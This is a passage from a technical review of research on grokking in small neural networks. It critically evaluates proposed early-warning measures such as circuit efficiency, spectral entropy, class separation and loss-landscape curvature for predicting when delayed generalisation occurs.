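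In most of these experiments, the network trained on new examples at every step, so it had nothing to memorise and the plateau was not grokking. Barak and colleagues did observe grokking on parity when they used small, fixed training sets and weight decay.

### How steady growth produces a sudden jump

Levi and colleagues showed with linear networks that accuracy can jump while the underlying improvement is steady. The same can happen when a generalising circuit competes with memorised answers. Suppose the circuit gives the right answer on every test example a lead that grows by 1 unit every 1,000 steps. The memorised part of the network pulls each example towards some wrong answer. The strength of this pull follows a bell curve across examples, with an average of 6 units and a standard deviation of 0.5. The network gets an example right once the lead is larger than the pull.

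| Step | Lead | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.0 | 0% |
| 4,000 | 4.0 | below 0.01% |
| 5,000 | 5.0 | 2% |
| 5,500 | 5.5 | 16% |
| 6,000 | 6.0 | 50% |
| 6,500 | 6.5 | 84% |
| 7,000 | 7.0 | 98% |
| 8,000 | 8.0 | above 99.99% |

The lead grows at a constant rate, but accuracy barely changes for 5,000 steps and then rises from 2% to 98% over the next 2,000. The jump would be even sharper if the pull varied less between examples.

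An observer who measured the lead at step 2,000 and knew that the average pull was 6 could correctly forecast a jump around step 6,000. Without knowing the average pull, the observer couldn't tell when a jump would come, or whether one would come at all. If the lead stopped growing at 4.5, it would have reached three-quarters of the average pull, but accuracy would stay near 0.1%. This may be what happened in Howe's runs that built the right internal structure and never generalised.

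In a real network, the pull shrinks while the right answer's lead over the wrong ones grows. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) tracked both in a transformer learning addition modulo 113. They split its scores into a part with the trigonometric form and a remainder, which they attributed to memorisation. In one randomly chosen run, training accuracy was perfect by step 200. By step 1,500, the trigonometric part was contributing more to the right answer's score than the remainder was. Test loss began to fall only at step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000. The researchers caution that the split tends to overstate the trigonometric part, and that it tracks the right answer's score rather than its lead, which is what matters.

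### Why the general method takes over

Varma and colleagues explain why a network that has memorised its training set would change its method even though it already gets every training example right. The loss keeps falling as the right answers get higher scores, but raising the scores usually takes larger weights, which weight decay opposes. They call one circuit more efficient than another if it produces higher scores from the same weight norm. When the generalising circuit is more efficient, training can raise the scores and shrink the weights together by shifting weight to it from the memorising circuit. In their account, the delay occurs because the generalising circuit develops more slowly.

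They tested this explanation in a small simulation with two fixed tables of answers, one correct on all examples and one correct only on the training examples. Training could change only the strength of each table. Grokking appeared when the fully correct table needed less norm and grew more slowly. When it needed more norm, the test loss never fell, and when both tables grew at the same speed, there was no delay.

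The weight norm also falls in this account, because a circuit that needs a smaller weight norm replaces one that needs a larger norm. Liu and colleagues instead treat the falling norm as the cause of generalisation.

Whether memorising or adding is more efficient depends on the amount of training data. Each extra example that a network memorises requires more weight norm, whereas a circuit that can already add doesn't have to change. Suppose that memorising needs 1 unit of norm for every 50 examples, and that adding needs 30 units regardless. Memorising then needs less norm than adding below 1,500 examples and more above. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical dataset size. The idea gave them several predictions to test.

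The most direct test compared the norm that memorising and generalising networks needed to reach a given score. The memorising networks were trained on random labels, which no general method can predict. The generalising networks were trained on large datasets and kept only if their scores were more than 95% trigonometric. As predicted, the norm needed rose with dataset size in the memorising networks and stayed level in the generalising ones, though it varied a lot between random starts.

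Varma and colleagues also predicted that a network could lose its ability to generalise. They trained networks on the full addition table until test accuracy was 100%, then continued training on a small part of it. If that part was small enough, test accuracy collapsed to near zero while training accuracy stayed perfect, which they call ungrokking. The collapse set in sharply as they reduced the number of examples, and at nearly the same number whatever the weight decay, also as predicted. They saw the same pattern on most of nine other tasks. This is the best evidence for the theory, because few people would have expected a network to lose perfect test accuracy just because it was training on fewer of the same examples.

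Near the critical dataset size, neither circuit should have a clear advantage, and a network might end up with a mixture of the two. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks, each on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six ended with middling test accuracy. In another run, which they chose as an illustration, accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million steps, stayed there for 10 million more and then rose to 100%. During that plateau, a forecaster would have had good reason to think accuracy had stopped improving.

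In earlier work, Nanda and colleagues found that their networks never generalised on addition modulo 53 with a weight decay of 1, but did with a decay of 5. They guess that the smaller table was easy to memorise, so stronger decay was needed to favour the general solution. The result is harder to reconcile with Varma and colleagues' theory, in which the strength of the decay can't change which circuit is favoured. The failed runs might instead have been too short, since weaker decay also slows the change to the general solution.

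Varma and colleagues acknowledge two other gaps. Grokking can occur without weight decay, as Power and colleagues' division run showed, so something else must sometimes favour the efficient circuit. The critical size also varies with a network's training history. Networks trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, while networks that had already grokked kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size "an oversimplified concept".

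The theory can help predict whether a network will generalise if trained for long enough, but not how long that will take. Varma and colleagues say they can't explain why grokking time rises so steeply as the dataset shrinks, or why the generalising circuit develops slowly.

### Timing the two processes separately

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how long networks take to memorise and to generalise, and used the results to predict which network sizes show a delay. They trained two-layer transformers of many widths on half of the modular division table, with ten random starts for each combination of width and prime modulus.

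A network can generalise without delay even when it is large enough to memorise its training set. Song and Ye estimated that their networks can store about 0.785 bits per weight. For division modulo 113, the training set has 6,328 examples with 6.85 bits in each label, or about 43,300 bits in total, so a network with around 55,000 weights should be able to memorise it. Networks well above this estimated minimum still generalised with no delay, as training found the general solution sooner than one that memorised the data.

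To measure memorising time, Song and Ye replaced the answers with random labels and counted the epochs until training accuracy reached 99%. This time depended mainly on how much of the network's capacity the data filled. According to their fitted curve, memorising takes about 37 epochs when the data fill a tenth of capacity and about 3,100 when they fill half. They measured generalising time as the number of epochs until accuracy on the held-out half of the real table reached 99%. Both times fall as networks get larger, but memorising time falls faster. Small networks therefore generalise first, but above some size the order reverses and grokking should begin.

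Across ten primes between 97 and 139, the size at which the two times crossed had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which every random start showed a delay. The actual onset was typically about 32% below the predicted size.

The agreement is less impressive than that correlation suggests. Song and Ye measured the generalising time on the real task, where they also measured the delay. The only independent part of the prediction is the time to fit random labels, which stands in for the time to fit the real training set. Since both sizes vary with the prime, a high rank correlation over ten primes is also fairly easy to get. The stronger evidence is that the crossing point gave a better prediction than the prime alone, although Song and Ye fitted and tested both predictions on the same ten primes.

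Song and Ye then extended the fitted curves to larger primes, which was a harder test. The two curves stop crossing at a prime of about 168 (95% interval 149 to 193), so no size of network should grok consistently beyond that point. They found five cases of consistent grokking above 168, at primes 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199, so the predicted trend was right but the cut-off was approximate. Nanda and colleagues had seen something similar on addition modulo 401, where networks trained on 30% of the table generalised immediately at all six weight decays they tried.

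The link between the crossing point and the onset also held when Song and Ye varied the weight decay, the learning rate, the share of data used for training and the arithmetic operation. The size of the error changed each time, so a numerical prediction needs new calibration runs for each set-up. Tests that varied the starting weights and network depth produced too few usable comparisons to be conclusive. Even with good calibration, the method can predict which networks will show a delay but cannot predict when a particular run will jump.

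### The problem of hindsight

The main objection to the internal measures is that researchers designed them after seeing the finished solution. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as the usual procedure, in which analysts work out the mechanism at the end of training and then apply the resulting measure to earlier saved copies of the network. For example, to compute restricted loss at step 3,000, Nanda and colleagues needed the five frequencies that the network would use at the end of training, and a network trained from another random start would have used different ones.

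Nanda and colleagues showed that excluded loss can be calculated without knowing which frequencies the network will end up using. They calculated it separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and took the largest value, and the curves looked broadly similar. Varma and colleagues' split into trigonometric and other scores also covers every frequency. But both methods still assume that the solution will consist of waves. Nobody would have known to look for waves without first taking apart a network that had grokked, which took a great deal of manual work. This can't be done for a task that no network has yet learned.

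Many quantities drift during a long training run, so looking back from a success also makes it easy to find one that grew before the jump only by chance. For modular addition, interventions on the finished network largely address this concern, because deleting the key frequencies destroys its performance. This shows that the finished network depends on the circuit, but not that a partly formed circuit always leads to a complete one.

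These studies, however, tested whether there is anything to detect during the plateau, and they found that there is. No measurement could give warning if networks reached the general solution by a chance jump, but on addition and parity they reached it gradually. The objection about hindsight applies less to the parity work, because its theory derives the early signal from the gradient at the first step. Earlier work on language models had linked small circuits called induction heads to a sudden gain in the ability to learn from context.

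Nanda and colleagues write that they "lack a general notion of criticality", meaning that they can't say in advance how much progress is enough to trigger the jump. Measures that don't require knowing the solution could remove the need for hindsight, but an observer would still have to know what value they must reach before the jump.

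## Representation measures that do not require knowing the solution

Restricted loss is useful only to someone who already knows that the network will add using waves. A measure meant for any task has to rely on a property that general solutions share, usually order in the network's representations, the lists of numbers that its hidden layers produce for each input. A network that computes the answer has to represent examples with the same answer similarly, and it may need only a few directions in representation space to do so. Memorising doesn't require this order, as long as the last layer can look up each answer. If the order develops during the plateau, a measure of it should change before test accuracy does, even if nobody knows what the network is learning.

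### Separation between classes

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, a single-author preprint, measures how well a network separates examples that have different answers. Each possible answer defines a class. For multiplication modulo 97, for example, all the pairs whose product is 13 form one class. Golwala records the last hidden layer's representation of up to 1,500 held-out examples and averages them within each class to find its centre. The inter/intra-class distance ratio is then

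ILDR = (average squared distance between two class centres) / (average squared distance from an example to its own class centre)

If the centres are 2 units apart and the examples lie 2 units from their centres, the ratio of the squared distances is 1. If the centres move to 3 units apart and the examples move to 1 unit from their centres, the ratio rises to 9.

The alarm goes off when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Golwala chose this threshold on one separate run and kept it fixed. In eight runs of a one-layer transformer learning multiplication modulo 97, the alarm always came before grokking, which Golwala defines as test accuracy above 95%. The average lead was 950 steps (standard deviation 250). A second alarm, which went off when the weight norm fell below 75% of its value at step 3,000, came an average of 450 steps after grokking (standard deviation 200). The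 norm alarm's timing was therefore at least as consistent as the ratio alarm's, and a threshold closer to 100% would have made it go off earlier.

The simplest forecast from these results is that the network will grok 950 steps after the alarm:

| Alarm (step) | Forecast | Grokking time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 | 5,750 | 5,300 | +450 |
| 4,400 | 5,350 | 5,400 | −50 |
| 4,600 | 5,550 | 5,900 | −350 |
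| 3,900 | 4,850 | 4,700 | +150 |
| 4,000 | 4,950 | 5,000 | −50 |
| 4,100 | 5,050 | 5,200 | −150 |
| 3,900 | 4,850 | 5,100 | −250 |
| 3,500 | 4,450 | 4,200 | +250 |

The root-mean-square error is 250 steps. Always guessing the average grokking time, 5,100, would give an error of about 470, so the alarm nearly halves it. However, both the 950 and the 5,100 come from the same eight runs used to test them. Two other experiments in the preprint provide eight more runs, apparently with the same settings. On those, the error is about 520 steps for the alarm and 760 for the fixed guess. The alarm still helps, but its lead ranged from 200 to 2,000 steps.

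The ratio also requires the correct answers to held-out examples. Anyone who has those can compute test loss, which often moves before accuracy does. In the run that Varma and colleagues tracked, test loss began to fall about 2,500 steps before the network generalised well. Golwala doesn't compare the ratio with test loss, or with a simple alarm on test accuracy at, say, 10%. The comparison might be close, because in four of five runs test accuracy was already above 30% 200 steps after the ratio's alarm. In those runs, the alarm was closer to detecting generalisation as it happened than to predicting it.

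The lead also changed a great deal when Golwala altered the set-up, using one run for each change:

| Set-up | Grokking time | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 97 | 4,400 | 400 |
| Division modulo 97 | 9,100 | 2,900 |
| Combining permutations of five objects | 20,200 | 14,800 |
| Multiplication, 20% of the table for training | 15,800 | 3,400 |
| Multiplication, 40% | 3,000 | −500 |
| Multiplication, 50% | 3,100 | 0 |

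Golwala attributes the results in the last two rows to plentiful data, which make the representations reorganise at the same time as the network generalises. But the rule could not have detected an earlier change in those runs, because it compares the ratio with its value at step 3,000, and the network with 40% of the table had already grokked by then. On the permutation task, the weight-norm alarm was also early, by 12,600 steps, so its lateness on multiplication does not hold across tasks either.

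Golwala reports no runs that failed to grok without intervention, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. In two runs, the alarm went off and the network had not grokked by step 20,000, but Golwala had cut the learning rate to a tenth when the alarm went off. Other interventions at the alarm could also bring grokking forward or delay it. These results confirm that the learning rate and weight decay still matter late in the plateau. To show that the alarm marks a special moment, Golwala would also have had to intervene at other times.

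### Spread across directions

An observer can measure a different kind of order without any labels. In a hidden layer with 128 units, each example is a point in a space with 128 dimensions, and a set of examples forms a cloud. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* measures how many directions the cloud spreads along. The calculation finds the cloud's independent directions and the share of the total variance along each of them, p₁ to p₁₂₈. The normalised spectral entropy is

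H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₁₂₈ ln p₁₂₈) / ln 128

H equals 1 when the variance is the same in every direction and 0 when all of it lies along one direction. If the variance is spread evenly over m directions, H is ln m / ln 128, so a value of 0.78 corresponds to about 44 directions with equal variance, and 0.61 to about 19.

The researchers computed the entropy every 200 steps from 512 training inputs. Test inputs gave nearly the same values, and each calculation took about 8 milliseconds. In ten runs of a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 97, test accuracy reached 99% at step 14,360 on average. By then the entropy had fallen from about 0.78 near the start to an average of 0.609. The researchers call 0.609 a critical threshold and claim that the entropy fell below it in every run, on average 1,020 steps before grokking.

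The entropy threshold of 0.609 and the lead of 1,020 steps come from different rules. The threshold is the average entropy at the grokking step, so some runs must grok before reaching it. Entropy at grokking ranged from 0.584 to 0.654 over the ten runs, and in five further runs with the same settings, three networks grokked while their entropy was still above the threshold. The lead comes from an alarm that goes off when entropy drops by more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps. This alarm came before grokking in all ten runs, but the lead is measured up to 99% accuracy, so part of it may fall within the jump in accuracy.

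The threshold also differs between tasks. It was 0.605 in a separate set of five addition runs and 0.655 for combining permutations. In the permutation task, the alarm based on a sudden drop came before grokking in only five of ten runs. The preprint lists the same threshold (0.589) and the same average grokking time (21,560 steps) for multiplication and subtraction. Two separate sets of runs would be unlikely to match on both figures, so the agreement between tasks may be weaker evidence than it looks.

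The falling entropy seems to reflect the circuit that Nanda and colleagues found. In the five further runs, the researchers also measured how closely the main directions of the cloud matched sine and cosine waves of the answer. The match improved as the entropy fell, with an average correlation of −0.82. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because any two quantities that drift steadily in opposite directions will have a strong negative correlation. Still, the correlation is what one would expect if a few wave patterns were replacing a diffuse set of memorised features.

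### Changing the spread on purpose

To test whether the fall in entropy matters for generalisation, the researchers blended 90% of each example's representation with 10% of another's during training. They trained the network to give the right answer from both the original and the blend. The intervention delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps on average (p = 0.044).

The blending might have worked by changing the weight norm, so in 30 control runs they also rescaled the weights to make the norm follow the same path as in ordinary runs. Two of these networks had not grokked by step 50,000. The other 28 grokked on average 8,304 steps later than ordinary networks (p = 0.00005). They conclude that the fall in entropy, not the norm, is the main driver of generalisation.

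The control is good evidence that the path of the norm doesn't determine the grokking time by itself. It is weaker evidence for the role of entropy, because blending can affect entropy only by changing what the network learns. Mixing in 10% of an unrelated example multiplies the variance in every direction by about 0.82 (0.9² + 0.1²), which leaves each direction's share of the variance, and therefore the entropy, unchanged. Blending also makes the training task harder, which could delay both the fall in entropy and the jump in accuracy without one causing the other. The researchers acknowledge that they have not ruled out side effects on training.

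Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, another single-author preprint, made the opposite intervention by adding a penalty to the training loss for any variance outside a chosen number of main directions. The penalty cut the average grokking time from 362,100 steps to 6,900 in feed-forward networks learning addition modulo 97, and from 66,400 to 33,000 in transformers. This is more direct evidence that compressing the representations helps a network generalise, since the penalty acts on the spread itself.

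More compression was not always better, however, because a low-dimensional representation helps little if it has the wrong dimensions. Feed-forward networks grokked fastest when Kazanskii left 64 of the 128 directions free of the penalty, and they were slower and less consistent with eight or fewer. Starting the penalty at step 500 or 1,000 also worked less well than starting it between steps 2,000 and 4,000.

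### Forecasting the remaining steps

*Spectral Entropy Collapse* also offers a formula for the number of steps left before grokking:

steps remaining = 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65

| Entropy now | Steps remaining |
|---|---|
| 0.78 | 13,300 |
| 0.70 | 4,700 |
| 0.65 | 1,300 |
| 0.609 | 0 |

The threshold's problem carries over to the formula. When the run that grokked at an entropy of 0.654 did so, the formula would still have predicted a wait of about 1,500 steps.

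Across all measurements taken before grokking in the ten runs, the formula explains 54% of the variation in the remaining time (R² = 0.543). Its errors have a standard deviation of about 3,000 steps, so the reported 95% interval is ±6,000 steps, more than 40% of the average grokking time in each direction. For a run expected to grok at step 14,000, the interval is 8,000 to 20,000.

They found that the distance from the threshold predicted the remaining time better than six alternatives, including the weight norm and the speed at which the entropy was falling. But they did not compare it with a prediction based only on the step count, which subtracts the current step from the average grokking time of earlier runs. The error of that prediction is the difference between this run's grokking time and the average. The uncertainty they report for the average implies a standard deviation of about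 4,000 steps between runs, so measuring the entropy reduces the typical error from roughly 4,000 steps to 3,000. This is a modest improvement, and the formula had an advantage because it was fitted to the same runs.

The ±6,000-step interval and the preprint's headline error of 4.1% describe forecasts made at different times. The interval covers the whole plateau, whereas the 4.1% is the error one step before grokking, as a share of the total grokking time. For an average run, that error is about 590 steps. Always predicting, at that point, that grokking will occur at the next measurement would give an error of no more than 200 steps. The 4.1% therefore does not measure how well the formula works in advance.

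The preprint's claim of 12,370 steps of warning has a similar weakness. The researchers count the warning from the first moment at which the forecast is within 20% of the true grokking time, which nobody can identify until the run is over. That moment comes around step 2,000 on average. The entropy has probably not fallen far by then, so the formula gives much the same answer for every run, and predicting the average grokking time each time would work about as well.

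### Early and late compression

In one experiment, researchers trained a feed-forward network and a transformer on arithmetic modulo 41. The feed-forward network's entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the supposed threshold, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. Its main directions never matched the periodic functions that make up the solution. The transformer grokked at about step 1,600. The researchers conclude that a fall in entropy is necessary for grokking but not sufficient, and suggest that feed-forward networks lack the right built-in bias for the task.

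However, feed-forward networks do grok on modular arithmetic, as Manir and Rupa's did, and they can take much longer than 80,000 steps. Kazanskii measured compression with the effective dimension, (μ₁ + μ₂ + …)² / (μ₁² + μ₂² + …), where each μ is the variance along one direction. If the variance is spread evenly over m directions, the effective dimension is m. In ordinary feed-forward networks, the effective dimension fell to half its starting value at around steps 15,000 to 25,000, and the networks grokked at around steps 250,000 to 500,000. The network that failed modulo 41 might have been between compression and grokking when training stopped.

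Under either explanation, falling entropy is a poor predictor of grokking. If the network would never have grokked, the fall was a false alarm. If it would have grokked after several hundred thousand steps, its entropy did not indicate whether the jump was near. The gap between compression and grokking also varies, since Kazanskii's penalty shortened it to a few thousand steps. Kazanskii found that compression came first in every successful run, but does not report how often it occurred in runs that did not grok.

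*Spectral Entropy Collapse* includes two other negative runs, the networks in the control experiment that had not grokked by step 50,000. Their entropy never crossed the threshold, so an alarm would correctly not have fired. These two runs and the one possible false alarm are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, particularly since both networks had blended representations.

Compression can also come too late to be a precursor. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, a preprint by the first author of the entropy study, tracked the effective rank of the embedding, roughly the number of directions that the input layer's weights use. In feed-forward networks learning addition or multiplication modulo 59, the embedding continued to compress for a median of 17,000 to 18,000 steps after test accuracy reached 90%. Truong then compared three architectures by how much of the total compression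 had taken place by the time of grokking:

| Architecture | Compression complete at grokking |
|---|---|
| Transformer without layer normalisation | 87% |
| Feed-forward network | 66% |
| Transformer with layer normalisation | 25% |

Layer normalisation rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard size for each example. Adding it, with no other change, moved most of the compression from before the jump to after it. Truong used few random starts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a threshold calibrated on one architecture could still be reached far too early or too late on another.

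Truong also found a setting where the networks reached about 99% test accuracy but the embedding hardly compressed, with its effective rank staying at about 42 through 200,000 steps. This result concerns the input weights rather than the last hidden layer, so it doesn't directly contradict the claim that falling entropy is necessary. But it shows that good generalisation doesn't require every part of the network to compress.

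### Cooperation between neurons

Some information is present only in a group of neurons and not in any of them separately. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, looked for such groups with a quantity called O-information:

Ω = (n − 2)H(all) + the sum over each variable of [H(that variable) − H(all the others)]

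Here n is the number of variables and H is entropy, the amount of information in bits. Suppose two variables are independent coin flips and a third records whether they match. Any two of them determine the third, but one alone gives no information about either of the others. The three variables hold 2 bits in total, so Ω is 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1. A negative value means synergy dominates, and in this example the information about each variable lies in the combination of the other two. If the three variables are copies of one coin flip, Ω is 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = 1, and redundancy dominates.

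Clauw and colleagues applied this to a two-layer feed-forward network learning addition modulo 97. They sorted its 250 hidden neurons into ten groups and searched every combination of groups for the most synergistic and the most redundant. With a weight decay of 0.1, synergy rose early, fell back, and rose again before the network generalised. With a weight decay of 2, synergy rose once to a higher peak and the network generalised sooner. They suggest that an early peak in synergy could predict whether a network will grok.

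Clauw and colleagues did test runs that failed to grok. Networks with a weight decay of 10 or 50 never grokked and had lower synergy. In networks trained without weight decay, synergy dropped and did not recover when the starting weights were too small or too large for grokking. But the failures under strong decay are easy to predict without information theory. At the learning rate of 0.03 used in these runs, a decay of 10 removes 30% of every weight at each step, and a decay of 50 multiplies each weight by −0.5. Clauw and colleagues give no lead time or alarm threshold, and they call for statistical tests before anyone relies on the result.

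### Compressible weights

A network that applies a simple rule should take less information to describe than one that stores thousands of separate answers. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, estimated this amount from saved copies of the network. They first rounded the weights and dropped the weakest directions from each weight matrix, as far as they could without changing the training loss by more than a set tolerance. They then compressed the result with a standard file-compression program and used the file size as the measure of complexity. When they skipped the first step, random detail in the weights hid almost all of the change in complexity during training.

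In networks trained on four arithmetic operations modulo 113, complexity rose during memorisation and fell as the networks generalised. Networks trained without regularisation (weight decay or any other pressure towards simplicity) never generalised, and their complexity stayed high, so using a fall in complexity as a signal of generalisation would not have given a false alarm for them.

This comparison is also easier than the one a forecaster faces, because the two sets of networks were trained differently. The regularised networks in the main experiment were trained with weight decay, noise added to the weights, and a direct penalty on the effective rank of the weight matrices, so some of the fall in complexity came directly from the training rules. A harder test would compare runs with identical settings, only some of which grok. DeMoss and colleagues set no alarm and report no lead time,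 and in their curves complexity falls while the network is generalising, so the measure is closer to a nowcast than a forecast.

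## Signals in the loss curve and the curvature of the loss

Training runs normally record the training loss, so an early sign of grokking there would require almost no extra computation and no test data. After memorisation, the training loss is low whether or not the network will generalise, but its fluctuations depend on its curvature, the rate at which its slope changes as the weights change. Where the curvature is high, a training step can overshoot a minimum and increase the loss. Some researchers have looked for signs of grokking in these overshoots, and others in the curvature itself.

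### Slingshots

In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) described a repeating cycle late in training, which they called a slingshot. They trained a small transformer on modular division without weight decay, much as Power and colleagues had. It fitted the training set by about step 300, but its test accuracy began to improve only after step 100,000. After memorisation, the norm of the last layer's weights alternated between growing rapidly and staying level. Each time the growth stopped, the training loss spiked and the network briefly got some training examples wrong. Its representations hardly changed while the norm was growing, then changed quickly at the spike.

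The mechanism they propose depends on Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based. Adam divides each weight's gradient by an estimate of the gradient's recent size. In simplified form, each step changes a weight by

η × gradient / (|gradient| + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. After memorisation the gradients are very small, but the division scales them up again, so the weights keep moving in steps of nearly full size. The network can still lower its loss by enlarging its last layer. The norm therefore grows until the weights reach a region too sharply curved for steps of that size. The steps overshoot, the loss spikes, and the weights land somewhere else.

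For a bowl-shaped loss, Thilak and colleagues show that the simplified rule always settles at the bottom if the curvature is below 2ε/η, whereas the limit for plain gradient descent is 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.001 and the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, those limits are 0.00002 and 2,000, so Adam loses its guarantee of stability at curvatures far below gradient descent's limit. They also found that the curvature along the direction of the update peaked briefly when the norm stopped growing. They present the mechanism as a hypothesis and say they lack a satisfactory theory.

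If they are right, a larger ε should prevent slingshots. It did, and grokking disappeared as well. With ε at 10⁻⁵, the network had not generalised after 500,000 steps. But this doesn't show that slingshots cause grokking, because a larger ε also slows all late training, and a network that barely moves would show neither. For a gradient of 10⁻⁷, the formula gives 91% of a full step when ε is 10⁻⁸ and 1% when it is 10⁻⁵.

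Networks can also generalise without slingshots. When Thilak and colleagues added weight decay, the network generalised about as well and much sooner, without clear slingshots. Most experiments on precursors use weight decay, so slingshots could not serve as a warning in those experiments. Even without weight decay, one run usually contains several slingshots, and grokking tends to coincide with the start of one. A spike in the loss is therefore more useful for detecting grokking as it happens than for predicting it.

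### Oscillations in the first few hundred steps

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, looked for oscillations much earlier in training. They record the training loss for the first 400 steps, filter out its slow trend, and apply a Fourier transform to split what remains into waves of different frequencies. The signal is the total energy of those waves, which equals the sum of the squared deviations from the trend. A loss that swings 0.2 above and below its trend thus has four times the energy of one that swings 0.1. (The abstract describes the signal differently, as the strength of the low-frequency waves.)

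They connect this energy to curvature with a short derivation. If training followed the gradient continuously, the loss would fall at a rate equal to the squared size of the gradient, and the curvature would determine how that rate changes. Under this rule the loss would never rise, so the oscillations must come from the finite size of real training steps.

Notsawo and colleagues trained transformers with about 400,000 weights on addition modulo 97 and on combining permutations. Their main comparison uses half the table for training and covers a grid of learning rates and weight decays. One heat map shows the energy over the first 400 steps for each pair of settings, and another shows test accuracy at step 10,000. The two maps look similar, and the researchers conclude that the energy can indicate upcoming grokking. The main text gives no alarm threshold, hit rate or false-alarm rate, so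 a reader can't tell how often this prediction would be right.

The method predicts whether a network will generalise within 10,000 steps, but not when. Networks that generalise at steps 3,000 and 9,000 count the same, and one that would need 12,000 steps counts as a failure. Notsawo and colleagues also count every network that generalises as having grokked, even if there was no delay. If the prediction works, it comes very early. In one of their runs, the network generalised at about step 7,000, roughly 6,600 steps after the prediction would have been made.

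A more basic weakness of the comparison is that the learning rate and weight decay affect both the early oscillations and the final accuracy, so the two maps could look alike even if the oscillations held no information beyond the settings. To show that the energy adds information, Notsawo and colleagues would need runs with identical settings, only some of which generalise. They note that high learning rates increase the oscillations without directly producing grokking, so more energy doesn't always indicate that grokking will follow.

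Their plots of the loss suggest why an early warning might exist. Along the straight line from the starting weights to the final ones, they found two low points in the training loss, only one of which also had a low test loss. They think the network memorises at the first and groks when it escapes to the second. They advise caution because a line shows very little of a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions.

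### Taking two steps in either order

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, proposes a measurement called the commutator defect. The evidence for it comes from three preprints, all with Xu as the only author. The calculation starts from the current weights and uses two batches, A and B, which are small random samples of the training set. It takes a gradient step on A and then one on B, which leads to the weights θ_AB. It then returns to the starting point and takes the steps in the opposite order, which leads to θ_BA. The defect is

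D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ × ‖ηg_B‖)

where g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches at the starting point and ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector. If the slope is the same everywhere, the order makes no difference and D is zero. If the first step changes the slope that the second step encounters, the two routes can end in different places.

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, with a value of 3. The loss on batch A is a parabola with slope w and its minimum at 0, and the loss on batch B is the same parabola shifted so that its minimum is at 1. With a step size of 0.1, training on A and then B takes the weight to 2.7 and then 2.53. Training on B and then A takes it to 2.8 and then 2.52. The final weights differ by 0.01, and dividing this by the product of the two first steps, 0.3 × 0.2, gives a defect of about 0.17.

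The example shows that the defect, which Xu treats as a measure of curvature, also depends on the size of the gradients. If the weight starts at 1.5 instead of 3, the two routes still end 0.01 apart, but the gradients are smaller and the defect is 1.33, eight times as large. Curvature can't explain this increase, because a parabola has the same curvature everywhere. Doubling the curvature of both parabolas leaves the defect unchanged, because the gradients double too. A rising defect may therefore mean only that the gradients have become small compared with the disagreement between batches.

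The alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its baseline, the median of the first three measurements. In Xu's first tests, on addition, subtraction, multiplication and a² + b² modulo 97, the alarm came before grokking (90% test accuracy) in all 12 runs. The lead averaged 1,117 steps, in runs that grokked at around steps 1,900 to 3,400. At lower learning rates, the lead was a larger share of the run, reaching 95% at a learning rate of 0.00003.

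The evidence across all learning rates is less complete. Xu reports that these four operations grokked at all six rates tested. With three random starts for each operation and rate, that implies 72 successful runs, but the analysis of lead times includes only the 43 with a detectable alarm. Many of the others were probably runs at high learning rates, which grokked within a few hundred steps.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* applies the same rule to SCAN and to Dyck, a task in which a network reads a string of brackets and predicts the nesting depth at each position. The Dyck networks had only 50 training strings. Here grokking means at least 98% test accuracy at three evaluations in a row. The alarm preceded grokking in all 15 Dyck runs that grokked and in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that did, while the remaining SCAN run grokked without an alarm.

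Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained networks on addition and multiplication at the same time. The alarm again came before grokking in all 15 runs, but the lead varied widely with weight decay, averaging 53% of the time to grokking at a decay of 1.0, 5% at 0.5 and 70% at 0.1. When the decay was 0.3 or less, the defect sometimes jumped to thousands of times its baseline before falling all the way back, while its rolling median stayed flat until just before grokking. In those runs, the early alarm responds to a temporary spike, and the lasting rise comes so late that it is closer to a nowcast than a forecast.

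### Raising and suppressing the defect

Xu also intervened in training to test whether the changes in curvature contribute to grokking. In one experiment, Xu shrank the part of the gradient outside 16 directions, chosen because the attention weights had mostly moved along them in an earlier run. Shrinking that part by 75% delayed grokking by 20–25%, and removing it completely prevented grokking in all 12 runs. When the 16 directions were random, shrinking the part outside them had almost no effect unless Xu removed it completely.

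Xu concludes that movement outside the main directions is necessary for grokking. The results support this, but they are little evidence about the defect. Confining a network with 290,000 weights to any 16 directions, even random ones, prevents grokking. The milder random control was also close to no intervention. Sixteen random directions contain almost none of the gradient, so this control shrinks nearly all of it equally, and AdamW cancels uniform shrinkage when it rescales the gradient.

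In the opposite experiment, Xu repeatedly pushed the weights along the direction in which θ_AB and θ_BA differ, by up to 500 times the size of a normal gradient step. All 27 runs grokked at about the usual time. On modular arithmetic, then, pushing in that direction does not bring grokking forward. The later preprint reports larger effects on the other tasks:

| Intervention | SCAN, grokking time | Dyck, grokking time |
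|---|---|---|
| None | 9,500 to 17,500 | about 2,900 |
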